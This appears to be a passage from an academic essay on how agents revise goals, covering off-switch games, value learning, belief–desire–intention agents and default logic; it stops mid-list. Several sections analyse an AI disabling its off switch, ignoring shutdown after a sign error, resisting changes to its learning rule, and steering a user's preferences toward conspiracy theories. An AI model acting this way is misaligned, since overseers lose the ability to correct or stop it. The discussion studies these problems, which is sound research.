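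Defenders of the third claim often say that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motivation to avoid it. Dung replies that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, these philosophers will conclude that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, but that doesn't make the machine any less dangerous. The same reply applies to the rationalist claim that a machine with one unrevisable end is not really giving and asking for reasons.

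If all three claims were true, the moral truth might still be bad for us. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a perfectly moral machine would convert all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of it. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way.

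Häggström also reports a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, that we picture an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every intelligent agent must discover and follow the same morality. There may also be a limited number of endpoints, in which case the one an agent reaches depends on where it starts.

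Reasoning towards coherence would probably work in this last way. A planner who starts out loving marshes and one who starts out loving engines could both answer every challenge honestly, revise what they could not defend, and still disagree about the bypass. So engineers who built a machine that was open to reasons would still have to be careful about the goals it started with.

### Agents that do not exchange reasons

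Roden objects to the second premise of the rationalist argument, which ties understanding to giving and asking for reasons. He argues that Brandom's account cannot show what every possible agent must be like, because it does not explain how creatures without language could have begun to follow norms. Brandom says they began by treating one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect. In one of his examples, a ticket-taker treats people with tickets as entitled to enter by letting them through a door.

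Following Anandi Hattiangadi, Roden replies that the ticket-taker's behaviour fits many different rules. The rule might be that people with tickets may enter, that anyone may enter, or that only people who have tickets and were born within five miles may enter. If the ticket-taker's attitude is only a disposition to open the door, nothing determines which rule applies. If the ticket-taker is already thinking about who may enter, Brandom has assumed the kind of thought he meant to explain.

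Roden also describes an agent he calls *hyperplastic*, which could make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure and remain an agent. People talk about beliefs and intentions to predict one another and to ask for reasons, but such talk would be useless to an agent that had to predict the effects of adjusting any part of itself. We could not interpret the agent in those terms either.

A Brandomian could accept that Brandom's account of the origin of norms is incomplete and still maintain that people follow norms. Roden does not show that a hyperplastic agent is possible. But the rationalist claims that *every* general intelligence would exchange reasons, and so has to show that such an agent is impossible. If the rationalist restricts the claim to agents that use concepts as we do, it provides no assurance about other agents.

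The expected-utility model would be no better for interpreting a hyperplastic agent's beliefs and preferences. We could find some utility function to fit whatever the agent had done so far, as we could for a robot that only twitches, but that function would not help us predict what the agent would do next.

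## Expected-utility models in which goals are uncertain or change

An agent that knows its utility function and foresees that someone may change it has a motive to stop that person. Decision theorists can avoid this result without giving up expected utility. They can model the agent as unsure of its goal, let the goal change over time, explain the agent's preferences by the reasons behind them, or include norms in the value of an action. Each approach allows some revision of goals but leaves something that the agent cannot revise.

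### Uncertainty about the goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a person who knows what the action is worth to her, she will allow the action only if it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore defers and leaves its off switch alone.

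The inputs are the action's possible values and their probabilities. The robot updates the probabilities when it sees what the person decides, but it doesn't change its aim of maximizing her utility or its assumptions about how her behaviour reflects what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The result requires her choice to depend on what the action is worth. If she tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth 1, while acting would be worth 2.

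The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who is never wrong | Deferring to a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these stakes, the robot gains by deferring only if it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be wrong. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to anyone, and loses by deferring to someone who might make a mistake. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would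 be of little use.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for a program to act without asking its user. In the paper's example, an assistant program is 90 per cent confident that its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. Booking the hotel outright has an expected utility of 40, and asking her first has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer will be misleading, booking without asking has the higher expected utility. A chance of that size is realistic, because people mishear questions, lie and deceive themselves.

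Neth also points out that a robot can learn from a person without deferring to her. Suppose the robot is 0.99 confident that its action is good and thinks the person is wrong 2% of the time. If she says no, its confidence falls only to about 0.67, so it would still prefer to act.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies to such worries that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen, and that an agent that cares about people should take it seriously even if it was confident before. For example, suppose a robot gives its action a 0.999 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. The expected utility of acting at once is about 9. If a person who chooses wrongly 2% of the time tells the robot to stop, the probability of disaster rises to about 0.047 and the expected utility of going ahead falls to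 about −37, so the robot stops.

This is a good reply for an agent that is roughly right about what people value. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects capable agents to be badly confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, needs to argue for it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how a programming error could produce that confusion. In Carey's example, a system has a one-in-ten chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a large loss as a gain. With the error, the system is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it calculates that going ahead is best in every case it considers, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. Carey concludes that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter before its uncertainty could replace a working shutdown button.

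Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot that could also learn by watching her might disable the switch, learn what it could, and then act on its own judgement. Researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot that has correctly learned what she wants may no longer need her to correct it, but whether it learns correctly depends on its initial assumptions.

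*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models an AI and a human who each know things the other does not. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less to the human, although it never makes their average outcome worse.

### Goals that change over time

In the off-switch game, the person's goals are hidden but do not change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks what someone should do if she expects her own values to change. In his example, Aneri has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But people often adopt the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then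 suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. To calculate expected utility, she has to choose which utility function to use, because her present values and her likely future values give different ones.

Pettigrew suggests that a person in this position should treat herself as a collection of selves with different values. She would combine her current beliefs with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the planner values a new road at 20 and the town as it is at 30, but expects to value the road at 50 after using it for a few years. If she gives her present and future selves equal weight, the road is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35, and she builds it. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.8, the road is worth 26, and she doesn't.

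Here the inputs are each self's utilities and the weights. The planner can update her beliefs about the world and about what she will come to value, but the calculation takes the weights as given. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set them. Averaging also requires different selves' utilities to be on a common scale, but the theorem that yields a utility function leaves each self's scale arbitrary.

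The average does not depend on how the future self acquired her values. The planner might come to value the road at 50 because she has met people who drive for hours to look after their parents, or because a road builder paid to have her hypnotized. She could give the hypnotized self no weight, but her reason for doing so would not come from either self's utilities.

A similar problem arises for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people towards one option. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object to judging a nudge by whether the person approves of it afterwards, since she may approve only because the nudge changed her values. Pettigrew uses the weighted average to look for a better test.

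*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) models the change itself, building on Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the planner glimpses a river gauge through fog and becomes 0.8 confident that the river is high. She thinks a flood has a 0.5 chance if the river is high and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Jeffrey's rule keeps those two figures fixed and gives a flood a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The 0.8 is the planner's own judgement and does not come from the rule.

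Bradley likewise treats preferences as a matter of making up one's mind. If the planner decides that shorter journeys are worth 5 instead of 60, then to be consistent she must value both the bus lane and the bypass less, to the extent that she valued them for shortening journeys. The model can therefore represent the ends challenge only as an event that changes an input, and the later steps are the same whether the resident convinced her or wore her down. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, also argues that Bradley's model is unrealistic and that it disregards information in the agent's own preferences, such as which options are similar and which she cannot yet compare.

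### An AI that can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should maximize if it can influence the preferences it serves. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each later one at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories yields a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

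Carroll and colleagues describe this with a family of reward functions *R*_θ, where θ stands for everything about the person's state of mind that affects his evaluations. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. To state what the AI should maximize, someone has to decide which θ evaluates each step. They compare eight ways of doing so:

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | Main drawback |
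|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Encourages the AI to make Bob easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Ignores what earlier versions of Bob wanted |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Can lock in his first values |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the AI | Rules out helping him improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of his values unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
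| Myopic reward | Bob's at the next step only | Still allows quick forms of influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Using Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, leading him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

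They also observe that the same mathematics can describe a different story, for which the intuitively right answer may differ. For example, a child might rate her first piano lesson at −100 and, once she has learned to enjoy playing, rate each later one at +100. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of a teacher who persuaded her to start. Carroll and colleagues infer that the formal structure alone may not determine which objective is correct. To distinguish the piano lesson from the conspiracy theory, we have to consider what the child and Bob come to value, and how they come to value it.

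### Preferences that come from reasons

A different approach explains why an agent has her preferences. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice have no place for genuine preference change. In these models, new information can change what an agent thinks of an action, but not how she ranks fully described outcomes. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) derive that ranking from the properties of the outcomes.

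At any time, only some properties of the options motivate the agent. Dietrich and List call the set of these properties her *motivational state*, *M*. She has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. In state *M*, she likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* if and only if the weighing relation ranks *x*'s properties in *M* at least as high as *y*'s. The model's inputs are the options, their properties and the weighing relation. Her motivational state can change, but the weighing relation stays fixed.

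Their example uses cakes that may be sweet or healthy. The planner's case works the same way. The bypass shortens journeys, building no road preserves the marsh, and the viaduct does both. Suppose her weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then preserving the marsh alone, then shortening journeys alone, then neither.

| Properties that motivate her | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Shorter journeys | The viaduct and the bypass equally, then no road |
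| Preserving the marsh | The viaduct and no road equally, then the bypass |
| Both | The viaduct, then no road, then the bypass |
| Neither | All three equally |

If the viaduct is too expensive, a planner motivated only by shorter journeys builds the bypass. If a resident then makes her care about the marsh as well, she prefers no road. If he instead convinces her that shorter journeys are not worth pursuing for their own sake, that property drops out of *M*, the set of properties that motivate her. *M* is then empty, so she is indifferent between the bypass and no road. The model can therefore represent the loss of a final end as a change in which properties motivate the planner, not just a change in the utilities she assigns.

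Dietrich and List discuss a version of the objection that, with enough properties and motivational states, their model could fit any behaviour, as a utility function can fit a robot that only twitches. One of their axioms limits how preferences can change. If a new property begins to motivate the agent and neither of two options has it, her preference between those options stays the same. So the planner can't reverse her ranking of the bypass and no road just because she has started to care about cycle paths, if neither option includes one.

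The model does not explain why a property begins or ceases to motivate someone. Dietrich and List say that this is a question for psychology, and they mention attention, understanding, emotional response and awareness as possible explanations. In one of their examples, a person who used to choose food for its rich taste starts choosing it for its effect on health after suffering from gallstones. In the model, an argument about the marsh or a glossy brochure could change the planner's motivational state, but neither could change her weighing relation. If someone convinced her that shorter journeys matter more than marshes, she would need a new weighing relation, and the model does not explain how she could get one.

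### A term for norms

The calculations so far have mostly valued actions for their outcomes. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whom Brandom strongly influenced, gives norms a separate place in *Following the Rules* (2008). According to Swindal (2012), in *Norms and Causes*, Heath begins with the beliefs, desires and outcomes of decision theory and argues that agents also need constraints on action. Without them, people who reason only about means and ends run into problems of collective action, such as each relying on others to do their share. The simplest way to add norms to the calculation is with an extra term:

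*V*(*a*) = EU(*a*) + *N*(*a*)

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of the action's outcomes, and *N*(*a*) measures how well the action complies with norms. On the planner's original figures, building the bypass has an expected utility of 40. If breaking her undertaking to protect the marsh has an *N* of −50, the total is −10 and she does not build it.

She could get a similar result by subtracting utility from each outcome to account for the broken undertaking. The separate term makes a difference if, for example, breaking her undertaking would prevent two other planners from breaking theirs. A utility function that subtracted the same amount for every broken undertaking would favour breaking hers, but a norm that applies to her own action would still count against it.

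But if the opening of a factory depended on the bypass working, the value of a working road might rise from 60 to 130. Building would then have an expected utility of 0.8 × 130 − 0.2 × 40 = 96, the total would be 46, and she would build. Since she would break her undertaking for a large enough gain, it may seem that the undertaking only ever lowered the expected utility of building.

People can have good reason to break a norm that they still accept. If a planner has promised to meet a resident at noon and finds an injured cyclist on the way, she should take the cyclist to hospital and apologize to the resident later. She owes the apology because the promise was still a norm when she broke it.

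With a finite *N*, any kind of gain can outweigh a norm if it is large enough. The gain could be the cyclist's life, a bribe, or a second saved by each of a million drivers. Brandom's bank employee might be right to take off her necktie if it caught in a machine, but the rule does not lapse just because she would *very much* prefer not to wear it. Whether a consideration justifies an exception to a norm depends on its kind as well as its size, but a single sum includes only its size.

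Making *N* infinite would not help, because it would violate the continuity axiom and even a tiny risk of breaking a norm would outweigh everything else. The planner could then never make a promise she might forget. She could instead use norms to remove options before calculating anything, or adopt rules that give some reasons priority over others. Either approach would be closer to how norms work, but the result would no longer be a simple sum.

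The formula also takes *N* as given. Heath thinks that social interaction generates norms and that reasoning can adjust desires, so his account allows both to change. But Swindal objects that neither Heath nor Brandom explains how a particular agent who faces several norms comes to act on one. The formula would give the planner an answer if she already had a number for each norm, but she would need another way to decide whether a number was right.

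### Revision as learning about a higher-order goal

An expected-utility theorist has a general reply to all these difficulties. Perhaps the agent has had one fixed goal all along without fully knowing what it was, and every apparent change of goal is a discovery about it. Researchers on AI have a similar idea, which they call *value learning*. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an agent with a probability distribution over different values, which it updates as new information comes in. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the utility functions that might be correct, the agent scores an action by

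EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*u*ᵢ) · EUᵢ(*a*)

where EUᵢ(*a*) is the action's expected utility according to *u*ᵢ. The probabilities change, but the list of candidates, the rule for updating and the higher-order aim of satisfying whichever candidate is correct do not.

This gives the planner a better way to handle the ends challenge. Suppose she is 0.7 confident that a road that shortens journeys is worth 60, and otherwise thinks it is worth 5. Building is worth 40 in the first case and −4 in the second, so its expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−4) = 26.8, and she plans to build. If the resident's argument lowers her confidence to 0.05, the value falls to −1.8 and she drops the scheme. The calculation now includes the change from 60 to 5, which it previously left out.

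It also gives her a reason to listen. If she expects his argument to show her which figure is correct, her expected utility from hearing him is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28, because she will build only if she should. She would give up as much as 1.2 units of utility to hear him. With fixed utilities, she would have given up some utility to keep him off the agenda.

The reply also seems to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A hypnotist could convince the planner that shorter journeys were worthless whether or not they were, so his success would be no evidence about their value. The resident's success is evidence, provided his argument would probably have failed if shorter journeys had been worth 60. The planner can therefore welcome the resident and avoid the hypnotist, whereas a maximizer with fixed utilities had no basis for treating them differently.

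But she needs to know beforehand which influences are evidence. On matters of fact, she can check someone's record: if a forecaster's traffic predictions keep coming true, she has reason to trust the next one. She cannot check in the same way whether people were right to change their minds about the worth of short journeys. She has to judge whether the argument was good, and the model takes that judgement as an input. An AI that learns from people has a related problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that nobody can infer from a person's behaviour both what she wants and how rational she is without making normative assumptions. If Bob clicks on conspiracy theories, the AI can treat the clicks as evidence of what he wants or as mistakes, and either assumption could fit his behaviour.

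Another problem is that the planner can learn only about goals already on her list. Suppose a resident asks her to think about a town where children can walk to school on their own, which she has never considered valuing for its own sake. If none of her candidate utility functions includes this goal, nothing the resident says can raise its probability. Adding "something else" to the list does not help, because she can't calculate an expected utility without knowing what that is. She could in principle begin with every utility function anyone could write down. But Carey points out that reasoning about all possible value functions is intractable, and what the planner learned would then depend heavily on how likely she had assumed each one to be.

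It is also unclear what would make one candidate correct. In the off-switch game, a candidate is correct if it matches the person's utility function, but she may not have one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a human has from uncertainty about whether the human has one. If the planner had no ranking of drivers' minutes against bus passengers' minutes until she thought about it at the consultation, the AI could not have discovered her ranking the week before.

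For the planner's own goals, the correct utility function might be the one she would have after ideal reflection. But ideal reflection must itself be defined, and it presumably includes responding to good reasons and resisting hypnosis. The higher-order utility function would then depend on the distinction it was supposed to explain, between changing goals for good reasons and changing them through hypnosis.

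Not every change of goal is a correction, either. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study particle physics. She need not have been wrong either time. Pettigrew considers the view that there is one true utility function and rejects it as implausibly strong. A theorist could still say that Blandine always wanted whatever she would want at each age. This description would fit any life, so it would not help anyone predict her next change or judge whether it was good.

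An agent whose higher-order function has definite content will have a motive to protect it. Suppose engineers program a system to learn what the townspeople want from complaints to the council, then realize that commuters complain far more than anyone else and want it to learn from a survey instead. The system expects the survey to favour the marsh. By its present standard, complaints show what the town wants, so it calculates that the new rule would lead it to build the wrong things. It may resist any change to how it counts complaints, even if it revises its view about roads every time one arrives.

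## Algorithms for keeping, defending and dropping commitments

A computer can run any of these expected-utility models once someone supplies the numbers. The commitment model's rule, "answer a good challenge or withdraw", is not specific enough for an engineer to implement, and it does not help an observer predict what an agent will do next. Since the 1980s, however, computer scientists have written programs that keep, defend and drop commitments. These programs draw mainly on other philosophers, especially Michael Bratman, and each covers only part of what Sellars and Brandom described.

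### Plans for an agent with limited time

If an agent tried to maximize expected utility afresh at every moment, the world might change while it was calculating and make its answer out of date. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, propose that the agent settle some questions and reason only about the rest. For example, someone who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes when making other plans that she will be there.

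This can save a lot of work. Suppose the planner faces ten yes-or-no decisions about her road. If she considers them all together, she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to compare. Once she has settled three of them, only 2⁷ = 128 remain.

Plans can also leave details undecided. The planner can settle on a bypass without deciding who will build it, as long as she decides in time. This helps with a difficulty in Sellars's account, where her intention to shorten journeys implied only that she shall do at least one of several things. For Bratman, the intention gives her a problem to solve, so she compares the available means and adds the one she picks to her plan.

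If she reconsidered the bypass every time someone mentioned a bus lane, settling on it would save her nothing. Bratman therefore holds that plans should be fairly stable. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he thinks an agent who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. Brandom's account lacked this norm.

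Sticking to a bad plan does not make it better, because an intention does not help justify itself. But Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, argues that a decision can remove reasons. If Melbourne and Tasmania would be equally good for a holiday and someone chooses Tasmania, she no longer has sufficient reason to pick up a map of Melbourne. Likewise, the planner can stop thinking about the routes she rejected.

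Bratman and colleagues turn these ideas into a design. A *compatibility filter* discards options that conflict with the agent's plans. A *filter override* lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions, such as offering a large saving. The agent then weighs that option against the plan. In their example, a robot named Rosie sets out to replace the tube in a faulty computer display.

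- Rosie finds that the contrast is simply off. The override makes Rosie reconsider, and turning up the contrast is so much cheaper than a new tube that reconsidering was worth the time.
- Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. After a complicated comparison, Rosie decides that repairing it is slightly better, but the comparison cost more than it gained.
- Rosie finds a slightly better spare tube on site and ignores it. If comparing the tubes would have kept Rosie from other important work, ignoring the better one was right.

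No override can get every case right. If one did, the agent could adopt every conflicting option it let through without deliberating. A sensitive override wastes time and an insensitive one misses opportunities, so designers can only choose which mistakes to risk. Rosie's override plays roughly the same role as the rule about challenges for Brandom's planner, since both determine what the agent should consider. But Rosie's override responds to problems and opportunities, whereas Brandom also asks whether the challenger is entitled to the claim.

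The filter can also be too strict. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) adapts a case from Bratman in which someone playing a video game can shoot at two targets at once. Hitting either wins the game and ends it, so she can't hit both, but aiming at both improves her chances. Núñez's norm permits this because it forbids her to add a second aim only if she believes that having it would prevent her from achieving the first. Under this norm, the planner may try to get a grant from each of two ministries even though the first to pay will rule out the other. A scorekeeper who strictly applied Brandom's rule about incompatible commitments would deny that the planner could be entitled to both aims.

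### The belief–desire–intention loop

Programs based on this account are called belief–desire–intention agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains that the agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are what it wants, and its intentions are what it actually pursues. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the loop that such an agent runs:

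1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the current intentions. If not, go to step 5.
3. List the options and choose which of them to intend.
4. If the current plan no longer suits the intentions and beliefs, make a new one.
5. Carry out the next action in the plan, then return to step 1.

The last step turns an intention into action, as volitions do in Sellars's account. An intention to start work in March stays in the plan until the first surveyor's visit is the next action, and then the agent acts on the intention. The program connects intention with action through a line of code, whereas Sellars relied on the meaning of "shall".

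Step 2 needs a rule for when to reconsider. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarize two versions. A *fanatically* committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. An agent with a *relativized* commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some specified condition holds.

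Suppose a program has the goal of getting the bypass built. If its commitment is fanatical, the traffic challenge makes no difference, because the town can still build the road even if it is useless. A relativized commitment can include a condition for dropping the goal, such as that the road will not shorten journeys, and the program then drops the goal if the resident convinces it of that. The marsh challenge requires another condition, such as that the route crosses protected land, and the ends challenge might require the condition that the council no longer wants shorter journeys.

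These definitions yield exact predictions, so the charge of vagueness does not apply to them. But someone has to list in advance the acceptable reasons for dropping a goal, whereas Brandom's planner may have to answer a challenge that nobody foresaw.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its intentions. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes the three types of agent they compared. *Bold* agents reconsidered only after carrying out their current intention, *cautious* agents reconsidered at every tick of the clock, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when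 the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Schut and Wooldridge later ran similar experiments on a grid 20 squares wide, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and measured the agent's score as a fraction of the highest possible score. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. When making a plan took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it made a new plan after every action.

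Martha Pollack, who had worked on the 1988 design, used a harder version of Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Agents also had to refuel, and they earned more points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of them. The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, then shrank. In a slow world, agents had time to consider everything. In a very fast one, ignoring a new opportunity did more harm, and both agents scored poorly.

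This seems to conflict with the finding that cautious agents win in fast worlds. A likely explanation is that Pollack's most committed agent still reconsidered occasionally, because its filter had an override, whereas a bold agent ignored everything until it had finished. Differences in planning time may also have mattered.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. Let *d* be its distance from the hole it is heading for, *D* the average distance from the agent to a square on the grid, and *n* the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps going if

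*d* < *D* / *n*

and otherwise reconsiders. If its hole is 6 steps away, the average distance is 10 and one new hole has appeared, it keeps going, because 6 is less than 10. If two have appeared, it reconsiders, because 6 is more than 5. When planning was free, this agent outperformed the bold and cautious ones at every rate of change. When planning was expensive, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

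The adaptive agent's rule is a rough estimate of whether deliberating has more expected utility than acting. Expected utility can therefore help determine how long a commitment lasts, so an engineer can use both models.

Cariani doubts that this estimate is good, since it ignores how many points each hole is worth. But working out the full value of every new option would take about as much effort as the deliberation the agent is trying to avoid. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent reconsider whenever a new option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. The planner might reconsider her bypass whenever someone offers a road that is £5 million cheaper, before she knows whether it is better overall. Cariani has not yet compared the proposal with its rivals in simulations.

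A different method comes closer to Brandom's idea of entitlement. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes agents that track the circumstances on which their reasoning about a subtask depends. When those circumstances change, the agents can notice that a step has lost its support and reconsider. They did better than less cautious agents in a fast-changing simulation, though the method may be too cautious for a static world. But no agent in any of these experiments can conclude that its overall task is not worth doing. A Tileworld agent, for example, can only reconsider which holes to fill.

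### Critical questions for a plan

To defend a plan, a program has to represent the reasons for it. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney treat an argument for an action as a justification that stands unless someone successfully questions it. They build on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied common patterns of argument and the standard ways of criticizing each. In their pattern, an action *A* is justified in circumstances *R* because it will bring about circumstances *S*, which achieve a goal *G* and thereby promote a value *V*.

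The planner's argument fits this pattern. The high street is congested (*R*), so she should build a bypass (*A*). Through traffic will then leave the high street (*S*), the average journey will fall to 20 minutes (*G*), and this promotes short journeys (*V*), which she values for their own sake. Each part of the argument is open to *critical questions*, including these:

| Challenge | Critical question | What the planner could show |
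|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Will the action have the stated consequences? | New traffic will not fill the road |
| Marsh | Does the action have a side effect that harms another value? | The marsh will survive, or the road matters more |
| Ends | Is the stated value really worth promoting? | Short journeys are worth having for their own sake |

Other questions are whether the circumstances are as she describes them and whether there is another way to achieve the goal, such as a bus lane.

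Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, represent the possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one to another, including actions whose results depend partly on what others do. This suits the traffic challenge, because the effect of a bypass depends on how many people drive more because of it. The agent first models the situation, then works out which state it is in and what others are likely to do, and finally chooses an action. Any of these stages can be questioned.

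Atkinson and colleagues define rules for dialogues about proposed actions and discuss two programs that use them. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, implement the criticism of arguments about such actions in the programming language Prolog.

The scheme captures Brandom's idea of entitlement by default. Unlike the planner's original calculation, it also includes the ends challenge alongside the other two. But people still have to answer the critical questions themselves. If the planner and the resident disagree about whether short journeys are valuable in themselves, a program can identify every argument that depends on that value, but they still have to decide whether to keep it.

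### Reasons that defeat other reasons

Two arguments for incompatible actions can both survive every question. A decision theorist would weigh them against each other, but in the philosopher John Horty's default logic, one reason can defeat another because it has priority. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory of this kind as a triple ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩, where *W* is a set of facts, *D* is a set of *defaults* (rules by which certain facts count as reasons for certain actions), and < ranks some defaults above others.

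For the bypass, the facts are that the road would shorten journeys, that it would destroy the marsh, and that the planner has undertaken to protect the marsh and the town has not released her. Suppose there are two defaults:

- *Journeys*: if a road would shorten journeys, build it.
- *Undertaking*: if a road would destroy something that the planner has undertaken to protect, and the town has not released her, do not build it.

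Suppose the undertaking has priority over the reason to shorten journeys, written Journeys < Undertaking. The facts trigger both defaults, which conflict. The undertaking defeats the reason to shorten journeys, so the conclusion is that she should not build.

If floods also cut off the hospital every winter and the bypass would give ambulances another route, a third default, *Hospital*, applies. It favours building any road that would keep the hospital within reach. If Undertaking < Hospital, the conclusion changes and she should build. As in Brandom's match example, each new fact can reverse the conclusion. If nobody has ranked the two defaults, neither defeats the other and the conflict remains.

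The Journeys default cannot defeat the undertaking, however much time the road would save. With the numerical term for norms based on Heath's work, a large enough gain could always outweigh the norm. Priority avoids this, but it also treats a road that saves ten drivers a minute the same as one that saves a million drivers an hour. To distinguish them, someone would have to add a default for exceptionally large savings and decide where it ranks.

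Defaults can also record a planner's reasons, which utilities leave out. Planners who assign the same utility to losing the marsh for different reasons would have different defaults. Anyone who can read those defaults can predict which considerations would change each planner's mind.

Each default works like one of Brandom's defeasible inferences. The logic determines what follows from the defaults and their ranking, but not whether the defaults are good. If the ends challenge succeeds, someone has to remove or amend the Journeys default.

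### GRACE and its moral advisor

In January 2026, Jahn and colleagues proposed a way to use and revise defaults in AI agents. They argue that current designs "flatten" an agent's decisions by combining what it is trying to achieve with what it may do in a single policy for selecting actions. Even if designers give the agent a reward function with several components, they are still turning practical, moral and legal considerations into one target. According to Jahn and colleagues, flattening has four costs:

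- People cannot see the grounds on which the agent acted.
- Norms that are only implicit in the policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.
- People affected by a decision have no explicit norm to contest.
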